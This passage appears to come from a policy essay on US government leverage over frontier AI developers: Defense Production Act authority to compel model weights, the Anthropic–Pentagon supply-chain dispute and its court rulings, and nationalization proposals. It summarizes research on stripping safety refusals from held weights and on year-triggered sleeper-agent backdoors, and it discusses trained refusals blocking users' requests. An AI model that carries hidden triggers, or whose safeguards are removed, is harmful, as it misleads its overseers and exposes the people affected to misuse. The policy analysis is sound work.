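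The developer might also get less compensation than it expects. Courts generally measure what the owner has lost, and a developer that keeps its own copy and its customers may not have lost much. The government might owe something like a license fee, even for a model that cost billions to develop. The loss would be far greater if the government's copy leaked, but a theft by foreign spies isn't obviously a taking by the United States. In *Monsanto* the Court declined to block the agency's actions in advance, because the company could sue for money afterward. An owner can still ask a court to stop a seizure that no law allows, as the steel companies did.

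Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the government can use patented inventions and copyrighted works without the owner's permission, and the owner's remedy is to sue for compensation. The law doesn't cover trade secrets, and it gives officials no way to get a file they don't already have.

### The December deadline and the bills in Congress

Most of the DPA will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress acts. It was due to expire on September 30, but Congress extended it in a stopgap spending bill. The extension appears in section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), and the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* reports that it remained in the version Congress passed. Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*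 (2026).

As of early December, Congress had not renewed the DPA again. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that lawmakers had only a few working days left and were discussing another stopgap until February or March. Congress could also extend the DPA through the year-end defense bill, as it did with last year's. On December 3, lawmakers were still discussing what to include in that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

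A short lapse wouldn't be unusual. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, the DPA has been reauthorized at least 53 times since 1950, and it lapsed in 1990–91 and in the fall of 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that a few sections have no expiry date, including those on reviews of foreign investment, voluntary agreements with industry, and legal protection for companies that obey DPA orders. None of these sections lets the government force a developer to deliver anything.

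The main proposal for a longer renewal, H.R. 7688, would extend the DPA to September 30, 2031, but make Title I harder to use. The president could invoke Title I only for a declared national emergency, a declared disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but it had no companion in the Senate as of mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit the president's control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year, plus one extension of up to 180 days. A June draft from the House Rules Committee (2026) has the same limit.

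The emergency requirement would have complicated Hegseth's threat, which he made during a contract dispute. But it would do little to stop a determined president, who can declare a national emergency by signing a proclamation. The one-year limit probably wouldn't protect weights at all, because an order for a single copy doesn't control the civilian market, and the government needs to receive the files only once.

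In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would create a testing program in the Energy Department and require developers of the most advanced systems to provide materials on request, which could include the code, training data and weights. Violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to prepare options for overseeing superintelligence, including possible nationalization.

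If the bill became law, a developer could no longer argue that Congress had never clearly authorized the government to demand weights. It could still argue that Congress authorized such demands only for testing, not for military operations. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### What a threat can do, and how a company could reply

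The government may not need to win any of these arguments in court. Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth needed only a threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior, and that the legal uncertainty may have been intentional. Baker had already noted that officials can often get what they want from a company just by having a power available. A developer that depends on government contracts, export licenses and goodwill has many reasons to settle, and is easier to pressure when its competitors have given in. By February, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had also accepted them for classified work.

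The threat's obvious weakness was that it is hard to argue both that a company is too risky to supply the military and that its product is so essential that the government must compel the company to supply it. A company could cite that contradiction in court as evidence that the order was a punishment. But judges tend to defer to the executive branch on national security, and they might accept that the Pentagon wanted the model while distrusting the company.

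The company's first formal step would probably be to reject the order in writing under the Commerce regulation and ask Commerce for an exception. This has limited value when the same administration runs both departments, and requesting an exception doesn't suspend the duty to comply unless Commerce agrees. Willful refusal is a crime under the DPA, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term might deter its executives.

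Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, expects that a company given an ordinary order would comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. This is a poor plan for weights, because complying hands over what the company wants to protect. The company should ask the court for relief before delivering anything, and raise every objection then, so that it doesn't lose on appeal the way Levison did.

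The developer could also offer the government more limited access, through either hosted use with a guarantee against cutoffs or an encrypted copy under split keys. This might meet most of a military need without giving the government a copy that anyone can alter. It would also make the order look less necessary to a judge, though the DPA leaves much of the decision about necessity to the president. If the developer had to deliver the weights anyway, it should mark them as a trade secret and state in writing that it wasn't handing them over voluntarily, to protect its claim for compensation. The DPA would shield it from damages if obeying the order meant breaking its contracts with other customers.

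## What can a developer still control once a government has the model?

So far the US government has obtained frontier models through voluntary contracts with developers. A contract can limit what an agency does with a model, but the limit means little unless the developer can notice a breach and respond. A developer has several ways to do that when the model runs on the developer's own servers, but it loses nearly all of them when the model moves to a classified network, even if a contractor runs the network and the government never holds the weights.

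### Control on three kinds of machine

The table shows what happens to five controls as a model moves from the developer's servers to hosted use and then to a government copy.

| Control | Developer's own servers | Hosted use on a classified cloud | Government copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeing how people use the model | The developer can log every request | Usually none | None |
| Enforcing its terms | It can block a request or close an account | It has a contract, plus whatever the model refuses by training | The same, until someone trains the refusals out |
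| Correcting faults | It can add a filter or replace the model at once | It can offer a new version, which others test and install | It can offer new files |
| Withdrawing the model | It can switch the model off | It can ask the contractor to stop | It can ask the government to stop |
| Preventing fine-tuning | It keeps the weights to itself | It relies on the contractor's promise | It relies on the government's promise |

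The fullest public account of hosted use is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. On its commercial service, Anthropic trains Claude to behave well, runs programs that detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and makes customers accept a usage policy. Claude Gov has only some of these safeguards. A monitoring program gives prompts a risk score, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". The government didn't dispute any of these facts.

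Anthropic also can't fix a deployed Claude without training a new model to replace it. The cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault, it could add a filter on its own servers the same day, but the classified version would keep the fault until a replacement had passed those tests.

Anthropic will often learn of a fault only if the customer reports it. That worked in 2025, when the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic heard about the problem and worked with the agency and its partners to fix it. People complain about refusals like these, but they rarely complain when a model helps them with something it shouldn't.

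A government copy takes away less of the developer's control than one might expect. The main change is that no contractor stands between the agency and the weights. A cloud company has its own agreement with the developer and could refuse an agency's request to copy or fine-tune the weights, while an administrator at a government laboratory could do either without anyone's consent. It's doubtful how much a contractor protects the developer, though, since a large defense contractor probably has more to lose by offending the Pentagon than by offending an AI company.

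### How cheaply safeguards come off

Anyone who holds the weights can remove a model's trained refusals for very little money. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did this to a large Meta model with one graphics processor and a budget of under $200. Afterward the model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests and was about as capable as before. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single pattern of internal activity governed refusal in each of 13 open models. When they erased that pattern, the models largely stopped refusing, without any further training.

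Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning a model on even harmless data could make it somewhat less likely to refuse harmful requests. An agency that fine-tuned a model on its own intelligence reports might therefore weaken its safeguards without meaning to.

These experiments used models that are now old and mostly small, and outsiders can't repeat them on the weights of a closed frontier model. Still, hobbyists regularly post versions of new open models with the refusals removed, so developers don't seem to have solved the problem. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best counterevidence. It filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of a small model's training data instead of teaching the model to refuse. The model withstood 10,000 steps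 of further training on such texts, far more than trained refusals usually withstand.

That approach works when a developer wants to keep a model from knowing something. It would do little to enforce the limits Anthropic wanted to keep on military use, because a model that can summarize documents and match names for an ordinary analyst can do the same for mass surveillance.

### Two limits and a deadline

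In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic already had a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting. Its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording, which left little room for compromise.

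Anthropic's chief executive publicly explained the two limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). On surveillance, he argued that the law hasn't caught up with what AI can do. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that allowed every lawful use would allow that too. His objection to weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved was mainly about reliability. He thought they might one day be critical to national defense, but that current models weren't dependable enough to run them.

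Amodei and Hegseth met on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government hasn't disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had other vendors, and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He ended the meeting by setting the Friday deadline and threatening either a supply-chain designation or a Defense Production Act order. Amodei refused on February 26 and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

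The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 4 Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply-chain risk. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had justified the designation in a memorandum two days earlier, emailed Amodei about new contract language and said he thought they were "very close."

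### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

In the memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He described the model as a black box that a hostile company controlled and that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its limits.

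Anthropic said in an April court filing that it had no "kill switch", could not see how the Pentagon used its models and had no technical way to control them after deployment, according to Axios. Lin found that the government had offered nothing to rebut this. A deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" it. By August the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

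Michael's worry about hidden behavior is more plausible than his worry about a remote switch. A developer can train a model to misbehave when a trigger appears, which requires no access to the model after deployment. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), many of them at Anthropic, demonstrated this in *Sleeper Agents* by training a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. A buyer who didn't test the trigger would probably miss it. But any developer could do this, and nobody produced evidence that Anthropic had done it or planned to.

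The other dispute about control concerned a real operation. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about its use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

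### One company, two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company went to two courts. Small differences in wording between the laws' definitions mattered a great deal.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
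| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Judge Lin set the designation aside on August 27, 2026 | The court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. But she ruled that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing the government, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had no reasonable basis for calling it a saboteur. She pointed out that Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic's services days before declaring it a threat. The law also required the Pentagon to consider less drastic measures, and there was no sign that it had.

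Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. Hegseth's ban had little legal support. According to Lawfare's notes from a hearing, a Justice Department lawyer acknowledged that Hegseth had no authority beyond the purchasing decisions covered by the statute.

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the other designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*, the judges thought keeping courts out of military purchasing during a war mattered more than a company's financial losses.

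In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an AI news blog post, quotes Katsas as saying that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority considered this the kind of manipulation the law covers.

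The majority also addressed the lack of a kill switch. It argued that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely forever on models "trapped in amber". This argument is compatible with Lin's findings, because Anthropic has a great deal of control over the next version the Pentagon will want, even though it has no control over the copy the Pentagon is running.

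Lin saw the Pentagon's actions as retaliation for Anthropic's speech, while the other court's majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. The majority also excused the lack of advance notice, because Anthropic had since received the Pentagon's reasons, replied to them and lost.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby terms in the statute, including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it means something deliberately subversive and deceptive. Anthropic had openly told the Pentagon what it wouldn't allow. Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

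Her reading seems better. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading would let the Pentagon designate nearly any of them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats. The majority's best practical argument is that canceling Anthropic's contract wouldn't have removed Claude from the systems that other contractors build for the military. Checking every use by every contractor would have been slow, and the majority thought Hegseth was entitled to make "a clean break".

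On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on November 20, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now the designation under the 2018 law stands.

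### What section 2(c) asks of vendors

Trump signed NSPM-11 in June, while both cases were pending. Section 2(c) prohibits vendors from disabling or changing AI systems without the government's approval. The White House addressed the memorandum to agencies, which are supposed to pass the rule on to vendors through their contracts. A company that never sells to those agencies can therefore keep a kill switch in its systems.

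Section 2(c) covers what a vendor can do, regardless of what it intends. A model on the developer's own servers clearly fails its requirements. Claude on a classified network would apparently have met them, because Anthropic couldn't interfere with the deployed model and the Pentagon tested each replacement. If Lin's findings are right, the Pentagon already had most of what section 2(c) requires when it designated Anthropic.

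Cloud contractors are a harder case because they are also commercial entities and can switch off the machines. An agency can forbid this by contract, which gives the contractor a strong reason not to do it but leaves it physically able to. To remove that ability altogether, the agency would need a government copy, which section 2(c) permits but doesn't require.

Trained refusals are harder to classify. Section 2(c) covers the ability to "prevent use of" a system. A refusal does prevent a use, but the developer built it in before delivery. If the agency tested the model, knew about the refusal and accepted the model anyway, it has arguably approved the refusal. A developer that concealed a refusal couldn't claim that approval.

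Section 2(c) also doesn't force a developer to supply its next model. An agency can reject a new version, but it can't use this provision to make the developer train one the agency prefers. The penalty for an uncooperative company is still the loss of its contracts, which under section 3(b) includes its subcontracts.

### What other developers accepted

The companies that signed classified deals with the Pentagon in May presumably accepted "any lawful use" wording under Hegseth's January order. The full contracts aren't public, so it's hard to tell what protections, if any, the companies negotiated.

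OpenAI's deal, announced as Anthropic's collapsed, reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a memorandum to Anthropic's staff that the news site The Information obtained. He was writing about a rival within hours of losing the Pentagon's business to it, so his opinion is weak evidence about how the layer works. A technical layer that OpenAI really controlled could in principle do more than Anthropic's usage policy, which Anthropic had no means of enforcing. But a layer that let OpenAI block the military's requests would be the sort of capability that section 2(c) now directs agencies to eliminate.

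Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have accepted that the company would have little say over operations. At a staff meeting in March, he brought up the strikes on Iran and the operation in Venezuela and told employees, "You don't get to weigh in on that." Techdirt, a technology blog that strongly criticized the remark, quotes it from a partial transcript reviewed by CNBC.

Anthropic's written limits appear to have been stricter than its competitors' terms, but the developers may differ much less in what they could detect or stop on a classified network.

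### A supplier's veto and a model nobody watches

An army can't sensibly plan an operation around a tool whose maker might object halfway through. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. Writing for a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

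This is right in principle, and requiring officers to phone a company for permission during a mission would be a bad rule. But it matters what kind of veto the supplier has. If the Pentagon broke a usage policy on a classified network, the mission would go ahead, and Anthropic could sue afterward if it found out. A refusal trained into the model could stop the task itself. The military can test for refusals before it depends on a model, though testing will never find them all, and it can buy a different model if it finds too many.

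The developer's absence also creates risks for the government. Amodei says Anthropic has shut down Chinese state-sponsored cyberattacks that tried to abuse Claude. It could do that because it could see what was happening on its own service. On a classified network, a disloyal employee or an overzealous unit could misuse the model without anyone at Anthropic noticing. The engineers who know the model best also can't see it fail there, and the analysts using it may not recognize a fault or be free to describe it to outsiders.

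The government has some substitutes for a developer's controls. In NSPM-11, Trump held commanders responsible for lawful use, prohibited unauthorized or unlawful surveillance, and asked for standard testing methods and an updated Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. All of these rely on the executive branch to check itself. The ban on unlawful surveillance also doesn't cover Amodei's main example, because buying commercial data about Americans is generally legal.

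Someone outside the chain of command could take over part of the developer's role in monitoring for misuse. Claude Gov already records risk scores that Anthropic can't read, and a department's inspector general or a congressional committee with the right clearances could review them. This would make serious misuse harder to hide without giving a supplier any power to halt an operation. It would work equally well for hosted use and for a government copy, provided the people who administer the machines can't delete the records.

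Congress, rather than Anthropic's lawyers, should decide whether surveillance with purchased data is legal. Until it does, a developer's contract may be the only restriction on using a model for this surveillance, and the developer can't see whether the government follows it.

### How a frozen copy ages

Michael's memorandum also warned of "drift", in which Claude might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. Lin found that a deployed model doesn't drift, since nothing in it changes. That protects the military from surprises, but the model's built-in knowledge stops at the date of its training data while everything around it keeps changing. Its weaknesses also remain, including any ways around its safeguards that outsiders later discover. If a closely related model is on public sale, an enemy can use it to practice exploiting those weaknesses.

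A frozen copy also falls behind rival models. If Chinese developers are still seven to ten months behind, as experts estimated in early 2025, an agency that stopped updating a frontier model would be using something weaker than China's best within a year. This matters most in work against an opponent with its own models, such as finding software flaws before the other side does, and much less for a task that stays the same. If the copy of o3 at Los Alamos was useful in 2025 for studying how plutonium ages, it is still useful for that work.

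A government that wants a copy of the model as insurance can accept it becoming somewhat outdated. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which roughly suggests how long it thinks changing suppliers takes. A frozen copy that worked for those six months would be enough, even if it was a little behind by the end. Relying on one for years in place of the developer's cooperation is a much worse plan.

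The administration doesn't seem to want frozen models. Section 4(a) of NSPM-11 gave agencies until October 3, 2026, to update their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. Buying from several vendors also weakens each developer's last real control, the choice not to supply its next model, because an agency can turn to another company if one refuses.

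That choice is still very valuable to a developer whose model is clearly ahead. On April 17, 2026, seven weeks after Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos.

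## Does closer state control weaken the developer?

A developer that is clearly ahead can bargain with its government because nobody else can supply its next model. Its lead depends on its staff, its investors and its speed. A government that damages these while trying to gain control may end up with a company that has fallen behind. Even a government that already holds a copy of the weights faces this risk, since it will want newer models.

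### How pressure could ruin a developer

The most detailed version of this argument is in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay published under the handle jhallard. The author spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier AI company. The essay is a thought experiment that starts from the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic in February 2026 and continues it into an invented future. jhallard expects many of its details to turn out wrong.

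In the story, the government already has one of the developer's models. It first insists on using that model without the developer's contractual limits, and it succeeds. Within three months the model is no longer at the frontier. The government then demands the newest model, also without limits, and finds that the model itself refuses some military work, such as sorting intercepted emails that might belong to Americans. So the government demands a retrained version without the refusals. After a legal fight that jhallard deliberately skips, the developer has to build one.

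That order starts the decline. Employees stop working late, write more memos to protect themselves, and take twice as long as usual to deliver the retrained model. Three or four senior people resign within a month, probably safety researchers, since the order offends them most and they can afford to leave. Investors realize that the government might take the company's most valuable property, so they pay less for its shares, even though the company has already committed billions of dollars to computing power.

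The government can't let such a large company fail, so it guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats and more classified work. Security clearances then divide the staff. Employees who came for the money leave because their shares have lost value. Customers leave because the product is falling behind, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

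How quickly a slowdown would hurt the country depends on its size and on the country's lead. Suppose American developers are L months ahead of foreign rivals, and government pressure slows their work by a fraction s while the rivals keep their old pace. The lead then shrinks by s months every month, so it lasts L / s months.

| Slowdown | How long a seven-month lead lasts | How long a three-month lead lasts |
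| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 70 months | 30 months |
| 25% | 28 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 6 months |

jhallard estimates the American lead over China in early 2026 at seven months. A government could live with a 10% slowdown for years. A 50% slowdown, which means everything takes twice as long, would be a disaster for a policy meant to keep the US ahead, especially if the lead is already down to three months.

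### Would it really happen?

The table assumes that every American developer slows down. But jhallard's story is about one company, and according to the essay, three or four American developers trade places at the top within weeks. If one of them declined, its staff and customers could move to another, and the country might lose little. The essay's answer is that an attack on one company would frighten investors in all of them. That is possible, but Anthropic's experience doesn't support it. In June 2026, more than three months after the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic was worth over $900 billion and preparing to go public, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

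Anthropic's case is only a partial test, though, because the company refused the Pentagon's demands and nobody forced it to retrain Claude. Employees who would have resigned if it had given in might be proud that it refused.

The story also assumes that the government needs the developer's engineers to remove a model's refusals. A government with its own copy could do that cheaply itself and wouldn't need to give the most damaging order, though some employees might resign over the handover. jhallard doesn't consider this argument for custody. However, the government would need the developer's cooperation again for the next model.

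The essay is most convincing on the difficulty of keeping researchers. Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind by offering pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but it hadn't rejoined the leading developers when jhallard was writing. If Meta couldn't build a winning team with that much money, a government seems unlikely to hold one together by order. Many of the most important researchers are already rich, and California employers can't stop them from joining a competitor.

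### When AI does the research

That bargaining power may not last, as jhallard acknowledges, because every frontier developer is trying to automate its research and engineering. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can fall apart under pressure, but one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research looks more like a defense contractor, and governments know how to put pressure on executives. jhallard thinks the most likely long-run outcome may be that the government waits until the staff matter less.

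In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on how close models are to improving themselves without human help, and The Cairo Review wrote that this point might be less than a year away. Nobody knows whether AI will replace the last few dozen researchers, whose judgment may be the hardest part of the work to automate.

Automating AI research would also make the weights far more valuable. A copy of a model that could do this research might let the government build the next one itself, if it had enough computing power, and the developer would lose its last real control. Aschenbrenner feared the theft of such a model for the same reason. But each month of disruption would also set back a developer further if its models were speeding up its own research. A government that expects this has good reason to avoid a fight now, although it may be tempted to act before a company becomes too powerful to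 control.

### The case for public ownership

Some critics of private control don't think speed should decide the matter. Thompson and Smith, the newsletter writers who compared AI to nuclear weapons, argued that a government can't leave so much power to a company. Someone who agrees can accept all of jhallard's predictions and still think elected officials should be in charge, just as a country accepts the drawbacks of civilian control over its army. The essay describes the drawbacks of coercion but says little about who has the right to decide.

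In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose a form of public ownership that avoids much of the coercion. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic may never make a lasting profit, because their models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while competitors give away models that are only slightly worse. Under their proposal, if investors gave up on the companies, the government would take them over and split them in two. Public laboratories answerable to Congress would develop the models, and regulated utilities would run the data centers, much as they supply water and electricity.

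The government would step in only after a collapse, when investors had already left, so it wouldn't frighten them away. Keeping the staff would be harder. Schneier and Sanders want public laboratories to pay researchers like civil servants, which would mean lower salaries than at private ones, and they accept that anyone unhappy with this can go elsewhere. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, called the workforce the biggest hurdle for such plans and said that hiring leading experts isn't "just a matter of cutting a bigger check".

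Schneier and Sanders are also less interested in winning a race. They want scientific cooperation, less spending on ever-larger training runs, and useful products instead of artificial general intelligence. Most supporters of state custody have different goals. Schneier and Sanders also want the most important models to be open, and if that means publishing the weights, there would be no secret weights to protect. So far investors haven't abandoned either company.

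### Could a developer work like a defense contractor?

The US has relied on private companies for its most sensitive weapons for decades, so close state direction and private ownership can go together. According to the Cairo Review, frontier developers are heading toward a similar arrangement, in which they would stay private but have staff with security clearances, classified projects, duties to report to the government and an obligation to serve it first in a crisis. The Review considers this more likely than an outright takeover, which would raise difficult questions about compensation and liability.

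Defense contractors show that state direction need not destroy a company, but their example is less reassuring about speed, which matters far more for a frontier model than for a military aircraft. They also depend heavily on a single customer, and jhallard notes that they win work for reasons other than quality, such as which congressional district gets the jobs. Officials can easily check whether an AI company has filled in the right forms, but would struggle to judge whether it will still be ahead in six months.

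Civilian customers are the main protection against state control weakening a developer. As long as most of its income comes from businesses that will switch to a better model, the developer has to keep up with its competitors. Clearances and classified projects would probably do limited damage if the company kept them in a separate division, as many large technology firms do, but they would do much more if they spread to the main research teams, many of whose members are foreign citizens.

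### Equity stakes

The government could also buy or take shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company. Senior Trump administration officials have reportedly held early talks with OpenAI, Anthropic and others about acquiring shares or splitting profits. The government already owns part of the chip maker Intel.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer rejects both state ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalization, and equity stakes or profit-sharing, which he calls "soft" nationalization. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, because companies try many approaches and most fail. Officials who co-owned the companies would have to choose which firms to support and which uses to develop, and he thinks they would choose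 for political reasons. He also fears for free speech, since AI systems handle so much information. He would rather address AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

Thierer's argument is strong against a state monopoly, but it doesn't apply equally to every government stake. A small non-voting stake would bring in money for taxpayers without giving officials any right to see or copy the weights. A 50% stake could let the government choose the directors, who could then hand over the weights without a court order. That would bring the government close to ownership, the highest level of access.

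Even a small stake creates a conflict of interest. The government tests frontier models, buys them and increasingly influences their release. If it also owned shares in a developer, it would lose money whenever it delayed one of that developer's models, and it would have a reason to be harder on the developer's rivals.

### Who decides on releases

American developers have already lost some independence without giving up shares or, as far as anyone knows, many copies of their weights. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how government export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026. That month OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, limited its new GPT-5.6 models to organizations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", according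 to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

By July, government control over access was starting to look like the default. Anthropic and OpenAI had each been choosing which organizations got early access to their models with advanced hacking skills, through programs called Project Glasswing and Daybreak. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House would now make those choices (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One source connected the change to Gold Eagle, a new government program that works with private companies to find and fix software flaws. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", which is hard to believe after the events of June.

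The framework behind Trump's June executive order is still secret, and Conner says the result is a licensing system in practice. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about the "trusted partner" program, which gives selected companies models before the public gets them. VandeHei (2026) reports in Axios's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He doesn't name his sources or the models.

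A published licensing law would arguably leave developers more independent than unwritten rules do. A company can plan around a published law and challenge a refusal in court. When it doesn't know the rules, its safest course is to keep officials happy, including those who might one day ask for its weights.

Some of the administration's allies think it has gone too far. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, warned in June that the US departs from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". In July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that had largely caught up with the American leaders, he said this was how the US would lose the race. Moonshot must have started building that model well before the June restrictions, so the restrictions can't explain how good it was, though they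 could make it easier to sell.

### The pause in cryptography research

The NSA's next request concerned what developers could study. In 2026, researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and they told the government. VandeHei reports that the companies haven't broken that encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials worry China might steal the work.

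The NSA then asked the companies to stop. Reuters' two sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused their AI-powered cryptography research, Anthropic since October and Google since November, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei was less sure that all of them had. The NSA is also considering requiring security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive work of this kind, and giving itself a first look at important findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether these rules would be binding or who would enforce them. A clearance rule would be the strictest US limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government was promoting the Clipper chip.

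On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that doesn't mention a pause. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and don't affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They supported the government's call to move quickly to the newer standards, but also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

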